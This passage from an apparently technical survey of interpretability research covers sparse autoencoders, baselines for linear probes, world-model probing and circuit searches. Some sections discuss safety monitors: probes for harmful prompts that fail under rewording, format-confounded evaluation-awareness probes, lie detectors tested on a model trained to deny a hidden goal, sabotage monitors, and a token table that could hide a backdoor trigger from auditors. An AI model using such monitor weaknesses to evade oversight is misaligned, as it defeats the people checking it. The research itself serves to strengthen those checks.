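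But the match was seldom perfect, even with ten tokens. It was closest for fragments of words and worst for punctuation and common words such as "the". The early layers of Pythia therefore do other work besides assembling words and names. Deleting the earlier text can also cause a mismatch. Models often direct attention to an early full stop or line break when there is no information to fetch, and the deletion can make an ordinary full stop serve this purpose. A poor match at a punctuation mark is therefore weak evidence that the layers use distant context.

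Unseen keys are the most direct test when the right answer follows from a rule. A model that correctly adds pairs absent from training can't be looking up stored sums. For arbitrary facts, an unseen key has no right answer, because nobody can work out what sport "Tim Jordan" plays. The experimenter can only check whether the model treats the key differently, as the DeepMind team did by comparing the sizes of the MLPs' outputs. Busigin and Pinter offer a related probe, which uses only early layers to detect whether a model has assembled a word. It scored between 0.94 and 0.97, where 0.5 is chance.

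A correct answer to an unseen question doesn't always mean that the layers derived it. The path-star models described earlier found paths that had never appeared in training, because training had already arranged the embedding rows to reflect them. A "new" key may also have been in the training text, which is hard to rule out for a large model. A wrong answer is ambiguous too, because a sound procedure may have received a poor embedding, for instance one that training hardly updated.

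A shared intermediate value is strong evidence of a procedure when an experimenter can move it between tasks. For example, Llama's sum of 14 from a question about months worked when copied into an ordinary addition. A value that is merely readable is weaker evidence. In Pythia's lookup layers, a probe can read that a first name is George, but this plays no useful part in finding the sport. The sport itself is partly readable before the lookup has finished, so it could be mistaken for an intermediate step. Shared structure in a layer's output doesn't show that the layer carried out a procedure either, because the layer may only have supplied the input for one. In Gould and colleagues' study, the shared last-digit component comes from a table of single tokens, which may only supply the input for the step from each item to the next.

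### What sparse autoencoders pick up

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to search a model's layers for meaningful concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite an internal vector $a$ as a sum of a few learned directions, called features:

$$\hat a = b + \sum_i f_i(a)\, d_i.$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, $f_i(a)$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active, and $b$ is a constant. For any one vector, most $f_i(a)$ are zero. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most.

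If much of the residual stream consists of entries for the last token or two, many features will represent those entries. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimated that 35% to 45% of the features in a widely used set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. They examined the first 21 features from layer 8 of 12 and judged more than half uninteresting, including features for "told", "example" and "recipe".

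They attribute this to the training data, where some short runs of tokens occur millions of times more often than others. An autoencoder can therefore reduce its error most by memorising the model's vectors for the common runs. Local text also remains prominent deep in the network. In every model and layer they examined, more than a fifth of the vectors were closer to the vector for their own last token alone, or for a near-identical token, than to that of any other token.

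Their remedy is to give the autoencoder a table $T$ with one vector for each token $t$:

$$\hat a = b + T(t) + \sum_i f_i(a)\, d_i.$$

The table starts with the vectors the model produces for each token by itself, and training then adjusts them. The features no longer have to reproduce what the token alone predicts. At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, autoencoders with the table reached the same accuracy with about 25% fewer active features, and fewer than 5% of their features responded to any single token. The table also helped in Pythia 1.4B, though Dooms and Wilhelm trained those autoencoders only briefly.

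It is less certain whether the remaining features are more meaningful. In a blind comparison, Dooms and Wilhelm rated 20 features from each of five autoencoders on a scale from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. For one common type of autoencoder, adding the table raised the average rating from 1.7 to 3.0. But the older public autoencoder scored 2.5 without a table, and they call the results preliminary.

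The token features correctly describe information in the vectors, but they mislead when someone takes them as evidence of what layer 8 computes. The table doesn't solve this problem for names and phrases, because it has no entries for pairs of tokens. It could also make a backdoor harder to find. If a single token triggers the backdoor, part of that token's effect on the vector may end up in the table, where an auditor searching through the features would miss it.

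Features that seem to detect reasoning are a more serious test, because safety claims may depend on them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected such features in the usual way, by comparing their activity on written reasoning and on ordinary web text. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features with the largest difference. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into ordinary text without reasoning.

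Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, depending on the combination. These figures include small effects and use each feature's strongest response across several ways of inserting tokens. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect.

Ma and colleagues argue that sparsity itself favours such features. Suppose vectors from reasoning text contain a fixed cue of size 1, such as the effect of "wait", and a varied part of about the same total size spread over 100 directions. The varied part then has a typical size of 0.1 in each direction. If the sparsity penalty subtracts 0.3 from every coefficient and sets those below 0.3 to zero, the cue keeps a size of 0.7 and nearly all of the varied part disappears. This calculation is idealised, and real autoencoders needn't learn these directions.

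Ma and colleagues gave a language model 248 of the features that didn't respond to inserted tokens. For each feature, the model wrote ordinary text meant to activate it and paraphrases of reasoning meant not to activate it. The model found counterexamples for every feature, and none of the features met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Many of the features responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

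The definition is strict because it requires a feature to be almost unaffected by changes of wording. A feature could respond to "wait" and still reflect something about the reasoning that usually follows it. Reasoning could also be spread over many features, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, so their results don't show that the models fail to reason. An auditor can quickly repeat the insertion test when a claim relies on a "reasoning feature", since selecting the features and inserting the tokens took about an hour on one graphics processor for each combination of model, layer and dataset.

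## Choosing baselines for layer-by-layer probes

Researchers often train a separate linear probe for a property on each layer of a model and plot accuracy against depth. They usually conclude that the model computes the property where the curve rises. Suppose one curve climbs from 50% at layer 0 to 90% at layer 20, and another climbs from 88% to 90%. Both probes reach the same accuracy at layer 20, but in the second case the embeddings already contained almost everything the probe could read, and the layers may only have preserved it.

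### Two curves that reach 100%

In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) plotted two such curves for the 26-layer Gemma 3 1B. Each probe's input was the average of the vectors at all positions in a short prompt. The first task was to classify adjectives in fixed templates as positive or negative. The 144 training prompts and 48 test prompts had no adjectives in common. The probe classified every test prompt correctly at layer 0. Accuracy stayed at 100% through most of the network and dipped to about 96–98% in the deepest layers.

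Using new adjectives in the test didn't prevent the perfect score at layer 0, because words like "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar embedding rows.

The second task added negation, so that "not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. The label was the exclusive-or of the adjective's polarity and the negation. With 192 training prompts and 64 test prompts, accuracy was 50% at layer 0. It was 59%, 64%, 56%, 73%, 88%, 97% and 98% at layers 1 to 7, and reached 100% at layer 8.

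The score at layer 0 is low because the probe there only adds up one term per token, which can't produce an exclusive-or. The rise after that shows that by layer 8 the layers have combined the adjective with the negation. As Leung points out, it doesn't show which heads or MLPs did this. It also doesn't show that the layers learned to do this in training, because layers with random weights can combine tokens too, and Leung didn't test an untrained copy of the model.

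### What each baseline rules out

A probe's score can have several explanations that don't involve the model working anything out. Each baseline below tests one of them:

| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 at the same token | The token's own embedding row contains the property |
| Average of all the input embeddings | The layers only brought the tokens together |
| Static embeddings | Ordinary word associations are enough |
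| Shuffled or random labels | The probe memorised the labels |
| Untrained copy of the model | Any network of this design would do as well |
| Held-out words | The probe learned particular words |
| Held-out groups | The probe only learned which group an item belongs to |

Layer 0 is a good baseline when the input is a single token. For longer names it can be misleading, because researchers usually probe the last token. At layer 0, the vector for the last token of "Los Angeles" contains nothing about "Los", so higher probe accuracy at later layers may only mean that attention has brought in the rest of the name. Averaging the input embeddings of the whole name avoids this problem by giving the probe all the tokens without using any layers.

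The difference can be large. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used linear regression to predict the year in which historical figures died from the vectors for their names. The measure was

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ is the average. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. In Llama-2-7B, the last token gave 0.31 at layer 0 and 0.78 at a later layer. The average of the name's input embeddings gave 0.52, so nearly half of the apparent rise required only collecting the tokens.

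**Static embeddings** from outside the model, such as GloVe, can serve as a baseline. GloVe gives each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that occur near it in a large collection of text. If averaged GloVe vectors predict the property as well as the model's layers do, ordinary word associations are enough to explain the probe's success. A classifier that uses only word counts can serve the same purpose, usually with TF-IDF weighting, which gives more weight to words that appear in fewer documents.

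*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. A probe at layer 11 was 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a text described. This is 54 points better than chance, but only 9 points better than the input embeddings (54.5%) or TF-IDF (54.6%).

**Shuffled or random labels.** In the same study, a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 10.6%, close to chance. Almost any such probe should score near chance on new examples, because shuffling leaves nothing to carry over from training. This control can reveal a leak between the training and test sets, but it is little help in telling whether a probe has memorised words. It is also noisy in small experiments. In Leung's first task, the gap between real and shuffled labels reached 73 points at layer 3, so the shuffled probe must have been right only about 27% of the time, when chance was 50%. Experimenters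 should repeat the shuffle many times.

The control task that Hewitt and Liang devised does detect memorised words, because each word keeps the same random label in training and testing. They applied it to probes for parts of speech on ELMo, an older language model:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% |
| Nonlinear with 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% |
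| Nonlinear with 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2% | 80.6% |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% |

The large nonlinear probe could have memorised most of its answers. Reducing it to ten hidden units made memorising harder and barely changed its score on the real task. Dropout, a popular remedy that randomly switches off inputs during training, didn't reliably help.

A drop in probe accuracy between layers also needs a baseline. With the two linear probes, accuracy on parts of speech dropped slightly from the first layer to the second, but accuracy on random labels dropped ten times as much. The second layer may represent grammar as well as the first but make it harder for the probe to identify the word.

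**An untrained copy.** An experimenter can randomise all of a model's weights, or keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the layers, which better tests what the layers learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) used the second method to test how Pythia-160m represents place names. A linear probe predicted the places' coordinates with an $R^2$ of about 0.45 at layer 0 and about 0.38 after the last random layer. The probe did only slightly better on the trained layers than on the random ones, though the difference in the final layers was statistically clear.

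The same paper compared BERT with 100 fully randomised copies on the sentiment of film reviews. Probes on every trained layer scored well above chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on the randomised copies. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) attributes this kind of success in untrained models to similarities between input embeddings that random layers preserve.

One random copy isn't enough for a significance test. If $k$ of $B$ random copies score at least as well as the trained model, the p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 0.048.

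Training can improve a network even when its probe scores are about the same as an untrained copy's. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on a trained molecule generator and 0.581 on an untrained one, but only the trained network could design useful molecules. In Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech probes, ELMo's second layer scored 96.6% and an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings scored 96.3%. On random labels, however, the untrained network scored about ten points higher, which suggests that its probe relied more on recognising words.

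**Held-out words and groups.** Testing on new words prevents a probe from succeeding by memorising particular words, but the probe can still use similar embedding rows, as Leung's first curve shows. A harder test uses a whole group that the probe never saw in training, such as a country. The best-known dispute about what probes reveal is largely about this test.

### The maps in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) asked whether language models learn only superficial statistics or a coherent picture of the world. They ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, along with four smaller collections, through Llama-2 models and trained linear probes on each name's last token to predict a place's latitude and longitude or a person's year of death.

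For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.91 for places and 0.84 for people. $R^2$ rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. It was higher for larger models, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

They also anticipated the main objection, that the geography could be in the probe and not in the model. If a vector only marks which country a place is in, a probe can learn where each country is from its training labels and still draw a good map. To test this, they held out one country at a time and measured, for each place in it, the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. In the 70-billion-parameter model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, where random guessing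 gives 0.5. The probe tended to put a held-out country in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. They regarded this as weak evidence for a real map, because the model could also be marking larger regions that cross borders.

Their curves began at layer 1, so they didn't show how much geography was in the embeddings.

### The same probes on word vectors

Barenholtz repeated the analysis with static embeddings, using the same names, kind of probe and train-test split. Averaging the word vectors in each name gave an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for the year of death, depending on whether the vectors came from GloVe, Word2Vec or fastText. Each figure covers the roughly 7,000 test names with at least one word in the collection of vectors used.

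Averaged word vectors can't tell apart two places with the same name, so Barenholtz also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article. Training fits this vector to predict the words around links to the article. The vector is still a fixed table entry, but it represents one particular place or person.

Only some test names have an entity vector, and those names are easier for every method, so the scores need two sets of columns. The first covers names with a GloVe vector (6,690 places and 7,316 people), and the second covers names with an entity vector (5,984 places and 4,707 people). Places have one score for latitude and one for longitude.

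| Source of the vectors | Places, GloVe set | Year of death, GloVe set | Places, entity set | Year of death, entity set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0 | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.31 | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B, input average | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.52 | – | – |
| Wikipedia2Vec entity vectors | – | – | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B, later layer | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.74 |
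| Llama-2-7B, later layer | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.82 |

Llama's own embeddings contain about as much geography as GloVe does. Its layers add around 0.3 to $R^2$, so they contribute something that the words in a name don't supply on their own. The entity vectors match Pythia on places and Llama on dates without processing any text. So if a model's early layers act as a table of names, as they seem to for athletes, looking up a name's entry could account for most of the rise in $R^2$.

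This comparison shows that a table could hold the information, but it doesn't show that Llama uses one. It also favours the entity vectors in two ways. Llama has to infer which place a name refers to, while Barenholtz matched each place to its article in advance. The vectors and the list of places both come from Wikipedia.

Pythia and the entity vectors tie on $R^2$ for places, but Pythia's median error is 1,192 km, compared with 2,448 km for the entity vectors and 758 km for Llama. Pythia must therefore be more accurate on most places but make some very large errors, which count heavily in $R^2$.

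Barenholtz also looked for the words whose vectors best track location. The vectors for the names of places further east tend to be closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while those for places further west are closer to American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue". A linear probe can add up many weak associations like these to predict location, even though none of the words is itself a coordinate.

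### How much depends on the country or century

To see what a high $R^2$ requires, Barenholtz built an oracle that is given each place's country and predicts the average position of that country's training places. It scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the models. A probe could therefore get a nearly perfect score without any information about where a place lies within its country. A similar oracle for centuries scored 1.00 on the year of death.

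Llama's predictions are much weaker within a single country or century. After Barenholtz subtracted each country's average, the correlation between Llama's predictions and the true positions was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. For GloVe, both correlations were about 0.05. No model's vectors put people in the right order within a century, and Llama's median error was 95 years. Barenholtz concludes that most of the transformers' advantage comes from sorting items into the right country or century, which richer word associations should also improve.

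That conclusion may understate what Llama represents. The people in the test set lived in 29 different centuries, so sorting them correctly by century would produce a fairly detailed timeline. Llama's vectors also contain more local geography than the ordinary probe uses. Barenholtz removed from the vectors everything a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on what was left. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing what the GloVe vectors could predict lowered them to 0.46 and 0.39, so word associations explain only part of this finer structure.

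When whole continents were held out, every method did worse than a constant guess. $R^2$ for latitude and longitude was −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama, −0.03 and −0.68 for the entity vectors, and −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe. This is evidence against a world map that a linear probe can read off, but the test is severe. A probe trained without the Americas has almost no training examples at similar longitudes, so it has to extrapolate. In Gurnee and Tegmark's test, a held-out country usually still had neighbours in the training data.

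The transformers still predicted years of death better than the static tables when Barenholtz divided the years into five periods and held out each in turn. $R^2$ was 0.19 for Llama and 0.11 for Pythia, but −0.11 for GloVe and −0.27 for the entity vectors. The positive scores are small, but they are the best sign in these comparisons that the transformers represent something the static tables lack.

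Gurnee and Tegmark also had causal evidence, which no static baseline can reproduce because word vectors don't generate text. They found a neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed its activity at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous work was written. This shows that the model can use the information, which a probe can't establish. But the experiment covered only one neuron and three works, so it doesn't measure how much the model relies on that information. The neuron might also be acting on a date that earlier layers had looked up.

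### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz applied the same baseline to two claims about inner states. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction that represents pain in 25 open models. They subtracted the average vector for control sentences from the average for pain sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". They used AUC to measure how well the direction separated the two kinds of sentence. AUC is the probability that a random pain sentence scores higher than a random control, so chance is 0.5.

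On the main set of sentences, the language models scored between 0.91 and 1.00, averaged word vectors 0.85 to 0.88, and the best keyword classifier 0.73. Independent reviewers had earlier concluded that the separation wasn't lexical because a keyword test failed, but keywords are a weaker baseline than word vectors. The models were clearly better than word vectors at the harder task of separating pain from intense positive experiences. All of them succeeded, while the word vectors scored 0.66 to 0.71.

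The original evidence that the direction represented pain rather than general distress was its low similarity to the fear direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12 in the language models. But the control sentences included descriptions of fear, so subtracting them had removed much of the overlap. When the researchers subtracted neutral sentences instead, the similarity rose to 0.58. With averaged GloVe vectors, it rose from 0.05 to 0.61. The low similarity therefore came mostly from how the researchers constructed the direction.

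The original claim about emotions came from Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about an emotion without naming it. They didn't release the stories, so Barenholtz used 709 that another model had written from the same prompt. Averaged word vectors identified the right one of 12 emotions 41–51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Using only the vector for the emotion's name still gave 28–33%. A story about grief contains many words related to grief even if the word "grief" never appears. Because Barenholtz used different stories, the result doesn't show how much better Claude's own vectors would do.

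Both original studies also changed a model's behaviour by adding their directions to its internal vectors. As with the time neuron, a static baseline provides no evidence for or against that effect.

### Probes for harmful prompts

Developers can use probes as low-compute safety monitors, for instance to flag harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that such probes were over 98% accurate when the training and test prompts came from the same collections. A simple classifier that counted short runs of words scored 84–100%, usually above 95%. Probes on three models already reached 94–98% after the first layer.

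The probes were sensitive to wording. After training on one set of harmful prompts, they recognised only 12–43% of the harmful prompts in another set, AdvBench. The researchers also had a language model replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When the researchers reworded the harmless prompts, the probes correctly classified 83–100% of them.

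When asked directly, three of the models classified at least 96.5% of the prompts correctly, so these failures don't show that the models can't recognise harm. The more likely cause is the training data, in which harmful and harmless prompts differed so much in wording that a probe could separate them by wording alone.

Several other studies have compared probes with word-level baselines. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) transferred probes for toxic text from one model to another and tested them. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) probed for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed for the capabilities a request requires, using both ordinary requests and 220 with deliberately misleading wording. In the table, percentages are accuracy and decimals are AUC.

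| What the probe detects | Word-level baseline | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 84–100% | over 98% |
| Toxic text | 0.90 | 0.93–0.95 |
| Sycophancy in Gemma 3 12B | 0.91–0.97 | 0.01–0.03 higher |
| Sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84–0.88 | 0.03–0.08 higher |
| Required capabilities, ordinary wording | 83–86% | 94% |
| Required capabilities, misleading wording | 36–39% | 60% |

The last two rows show that the probe's lead over the best word-level baseline depends on the test prompts. The lead was 8 points on ordinary requests and 22 points on requests with misleading wording, although both classifiers did much worse on the misleading ones. The probe was therefore using information that the word-level classifiers missed, but it also depended partly on the wording. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found that its probe did significantly better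 than TF-IDF on new datasets.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires a probe to beat TF-IDF by at least 10 percentage points. This rule is sensible when there is room for improvement, but no probe could meet it if the baseline already scored 97%. In that case, the auditor needs harder test prompts.

The baseline also has to be good. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, TF-IDF's score for toxicity fell from 0.90 to 0.84 when it was trained on 500 labels instead of about 5,000, so training the baseline on too little data makes the probe look better. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tried single words, pairs of words, short character sequences, and prompt length as baselines, and used the best one. For unsafe prompts, this was character sequences.

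All these baselines largely ignore word order, so a small language model can provide a stronger one. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) probed a 70-billion-parameter model for signs that a prompt would derail its response. Accuracy was 63% at layer 0 and peaked at 87%. The same kind of probe on an unrelated 1-billion-parameter model reached 72%, although that model had never produced the responses. At least 9 of the 24 points gained after layer 0 may therefore reflect properties of the prompt that any competent model would represent.

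Sometimes the confounding cue is the prompt's format rather than its words. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) tested a probe meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated. The probe's AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.58 for prompt length and 0.60 for the number of special characters. These baselines are too crude to rule out other formatting cues. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), a similar probe labelled 94.5% of ordinary requests as evaluations after the researchers rewrote them in the style of a benchmark. Training on examples in which format and context varied separately cut this error rate to 7.2%.

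### Probes for deception

Lie detectors have the same problem if lies and honest answers differ in wording or topic. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) built three datasets to check for such cues and concluded that some earlier probes probably relied on them. Passing these checks is not enough, because one earlier probe on Gemma 4 31B scored almost perfectly on all three datasets but only 0.17 in another condition. Chance is 0.5, so the probe was mostly ranking the answers in the wrong order.

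The best way to rule out wording as the explanation for a probe's accuracy is to compare a lie and an honest statement that use the same words. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Telling FIBS* with two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. One had been trained to have it, so its denial was a lie, while the other was telling the truth. A probe trained on other examples of deception separated the two sets of denials with an AUC of 0.995. No word-level baseline could beat chance here because the text is the same, and so are the input embeddings unless fine-tuning changed them.

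The probe might still have been detecting some other difference between the two models, but a second test makes this less likely. Within a single model, probes distinguished transcripts about its real hidden goal from transcripts about other goals with an AUC of up to 0.997. The wording differs in that test but the model is the same, so neither wording nor a constant difference between models can easily explain both results.

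Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared their probes with a much stronger baseline than word counts: language models that read a transcript of an agent's actions and looked for sabotage. On two sets of simulated tasks, the probes scored 0.987 and 0.980, and the best text monitors scored 0.977 and 0.976. Most of the sabotage was therefore visible in the text, and the probes' main advantage on these tasks was their much lower cost.

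## Checking what a circuit search takes for granted

A probe can't show whether a model uses the information the probe finds, so researchers often turn to circuit searches, which change the model's internal values and measure the effect on its output. Most searches test only attention heads and MLPs, and leave the embedding and unembedding matrices intact. A search can therefore describe the layers correctly and still miss an answer stored in those matrices.

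### How a search removes connections

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates the usual procedure for finding circuits with an algorithm called ACDC. In one test case, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The experimenter collects such prompts and corrupted versions in which the first year ends in 01, so that almost any ending makes sense.

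ACDC treats the model as a graph in which edges carry the output of one component to another. It starts at the output and works backwards. At each edge, it replaces the value passing along the edge with the value from the corrupted prompt, and removes the edge for good if

$$D(G \,\|\, H \text{ without the edge}) - D(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

Here $G$ is the full model, $H$ is what remains of it so far, and $\tau$ is a threshold. $D$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far $H$'s predictions are from $G$'s. In the example with years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

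A circuit search can only find components that the experimenter has made into nodes. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025), the nodes are attention layers and MLPs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives attention heads and MLP layers as examples of nodes. In these graphs, the embedding is a fixed input that the search cannot prune. Some searches include embedding nodes, but they keep or drop a token's whole row at once. They nearly always keep it, because without it the rest of the network couldn't distinguish the two prompts that the search compares.

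Patching the embedding can't show where the model stores the answer either. As with the toy networks earlier, copying the differing rows from the corrupted prompt turns the clean run into the corrupted run in every case.

A table's contribution can also cancel. Suppose an experimenter contrasts "The Louvre is in" with "The Colosseum is in" and measures the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Both prompts end in "in", so the direct path at the last token adds the same amount to both, say 2 in favour of "Paris":

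| | Direct path | Layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Louvre is in" | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| "The Colosseum is in" | 2 | −6 | −4 |

The search tries to remove the direct path by replacing its value, 2, with another 2. Nothing changes, so the search prunes the path, but the path still adds 2 to every later measurement.

### What a circuit's score leaves out

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing circuit searches, score a circuit $C$ by its faithfulness:

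$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $N$ is the full model, $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced by its corrupted value, and $m$ is the difference between two answers' scores. In the Louvre example, a circuit that includes the layers but not the direct path scores $(5+4)/(5+4) = 100\%$. The direct path supplied 40% of the model's lead for "Paris", but it is part of all three terms, so it cancels.

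The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Its summary scores include the area under the resulting curve and the area between the curve and 1. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same scores. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), size is a weighted count of edges, so the amount of information in a table doesn't affect it. GPT-2 small's embedding matrix has about 38 million entries, nearly a third of the model's parameters. A circuit with 1% of the edges can look very small and still depend on every entry in that matrix.

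The toy networks that square a number modulo 11 show that a circuit can score 100% without revealing where the table is stored. Network B has its table in the MLP, and its circuit runs from the embedding through the MLP to the output and scores 100%. The altered version of network A gives the same circuit and the same score, even though its embedding holds the table and its MLP only copies the answer. In the original network A, the layers do nothing, so if the embedding stays fixed while the search corrupts everything else, $m(\varnothing)$ equals $m(N)$ and faithfulness is 0/0.

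A table can also act as a backup that the search never tests. If an MLP and an embedding that the search leaves intact both supply the answer, corrupting the MLP doesn't change the output. The search then prunes the MLP and reports a circuit that seems to depend on fewer components than it does. If the search can prune either one, the result can depend on which it tests first. Conmy and colleagues found one case where the testing order changed the result.

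A high score also doesn't show that training created the mechanism. A search on Zhong and Andreas's models with random layers could return a circuit of heads and MLPs that still have their random initial weights.

### A model that represents the textbook steps without passing them on

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, studied a task with known intermediate steps. They trained three 10-layer transformers to extract one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. The position $D$ counts from the right, starting at 0, and the answer is

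$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

In base 16, for example, 255 has two digits, both equal to 15, so the answer is 15 for $D = 0$ and $D = 1$, and 00 for $D = 2$. The numbers ranged from 0 to 999 and the bases from 2 to 30. The models averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that they had not seen in training.

The textbook method computes $B^D$, divides $N$ by it, rounds down and takes the remainder. Linear probes could read all of these quantities, in roughly the expected order:

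| Quantity | Best probe $R^2$ | Where | $R^2$ from $N$, $B$ and $D$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | 1.00 | token for $D$, layer 0 | 0.25 |
| $N/B^D$, before and after rounding | 0.96 | token for $D$, layer 2 | 0.50 |
| Answer | 0.94 | second output position, layer 9 | 0.33 |

The last column comes from a linear regression on the three raw inputs, so simple correlations with the inputs don't explain the probes' success.

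"Layer 0" here appears to mean the residual stream after the first layer, not the bare embedding. The embedding row for $D$ is the same for every base, so the stream at that position can contain $B^D$ only after attention brings in the base.

The perfect score for $B^D$ is also weaker evidence than it seems. The probes used only the held-out examples, which included at most ten bases, so $B^D$ took at most a few dozen values. Because the researchers shuffled the examples before dividing them into training and test folds, the same pairs of base and position could occur in both. A probe could then succeed by recognising each pair, without any representation of powers.

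Probes on untrained copies support this caution, since they could already read the intermediate quantities to a substantial degree, in some cases nearly as well as after training. Training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained copy's $R^2$ and a perfect score for $B^D$, but at most about 33% for the two quotients at the token for $D$.

Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions take from the token for $D$. When they blocked attention to that token in all ten layers, accuracy fell to 32.06%. Blocking it only in the last eight layers left accuracy at 91.04%, but blocking it in the second layer as well reduced accuracy to 35.06%. The second layer reads the token's vector early, before the quotients are most readable. Blocking only the first two layers left accuracy at 73.08%, and blocking the first three left it at 55.85%, so later layers contribute too.

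The most informative test used pairs of prompts. The experimenters ran a donor prompt, saved the keys and values that attention would read from the token for $D$, and inserted them into a run on the original prompt. They did this in every layer, but only for what the output positions read. Each donor differed from the original in one input and had a different answer:

| Donor differs in | Original answer | Donor's answer |
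|---|---|---|
| Number | 100% | 0% |
| Base | 100% | 0% |
| Digit position | 0% | 99.84% |

If this route carried $N/B^D$, changing the number or the base should have changed the answer. It didn't, so the route carries only the requested digit position, at least as far as it affects the output. When the experimenters patched only the second layer, the models gave the donor's answer 67.63% of the time and the original answer 25.11% of the time. The rate of donor answers ranged from 43% to 81% across the three models, so the signal isn't confined to one layer.

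"Computed" in the paper's title means "used to produce the answer". The quotients are present at the token for $D$, but the output positions don't use them from there.

A circuit search then tested whether the model might combine the inputs elsewhere. It blocked attention connections between positions one at a time and kept them only if blocking them clearly reduced accuracy. The resulting circuits retained about 20% of the candidate connections, counted layer by layer, and were right 93.40% of the time. The number, the base and the digit position mostly reached the output positions by separate routes, and 17 of the 18 routes appeared in all three models. In 27 repeats with different thresholds, the search never found a stable route that combined all three inputs earlier.

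The search blocked only attention, so the embeddings, the unembedding and every MLP stayed intact. The 93.40% result shows that the model can do without most of its attention connections on this task, but not that it can do without 80% of its computation, or that the circuit is the smallest or only one.

Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine the three inputs. The model succeeds on new combinations of number and base, which rules out a table with an answer for each combination, but it could still use smaller tables. Only 134 pairs of base and digit position occur in the task. The MLPs at the output could store an entry for each pair that determines how to treat the number, or they could do something closer to arithmetic.

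### What causal tracing located

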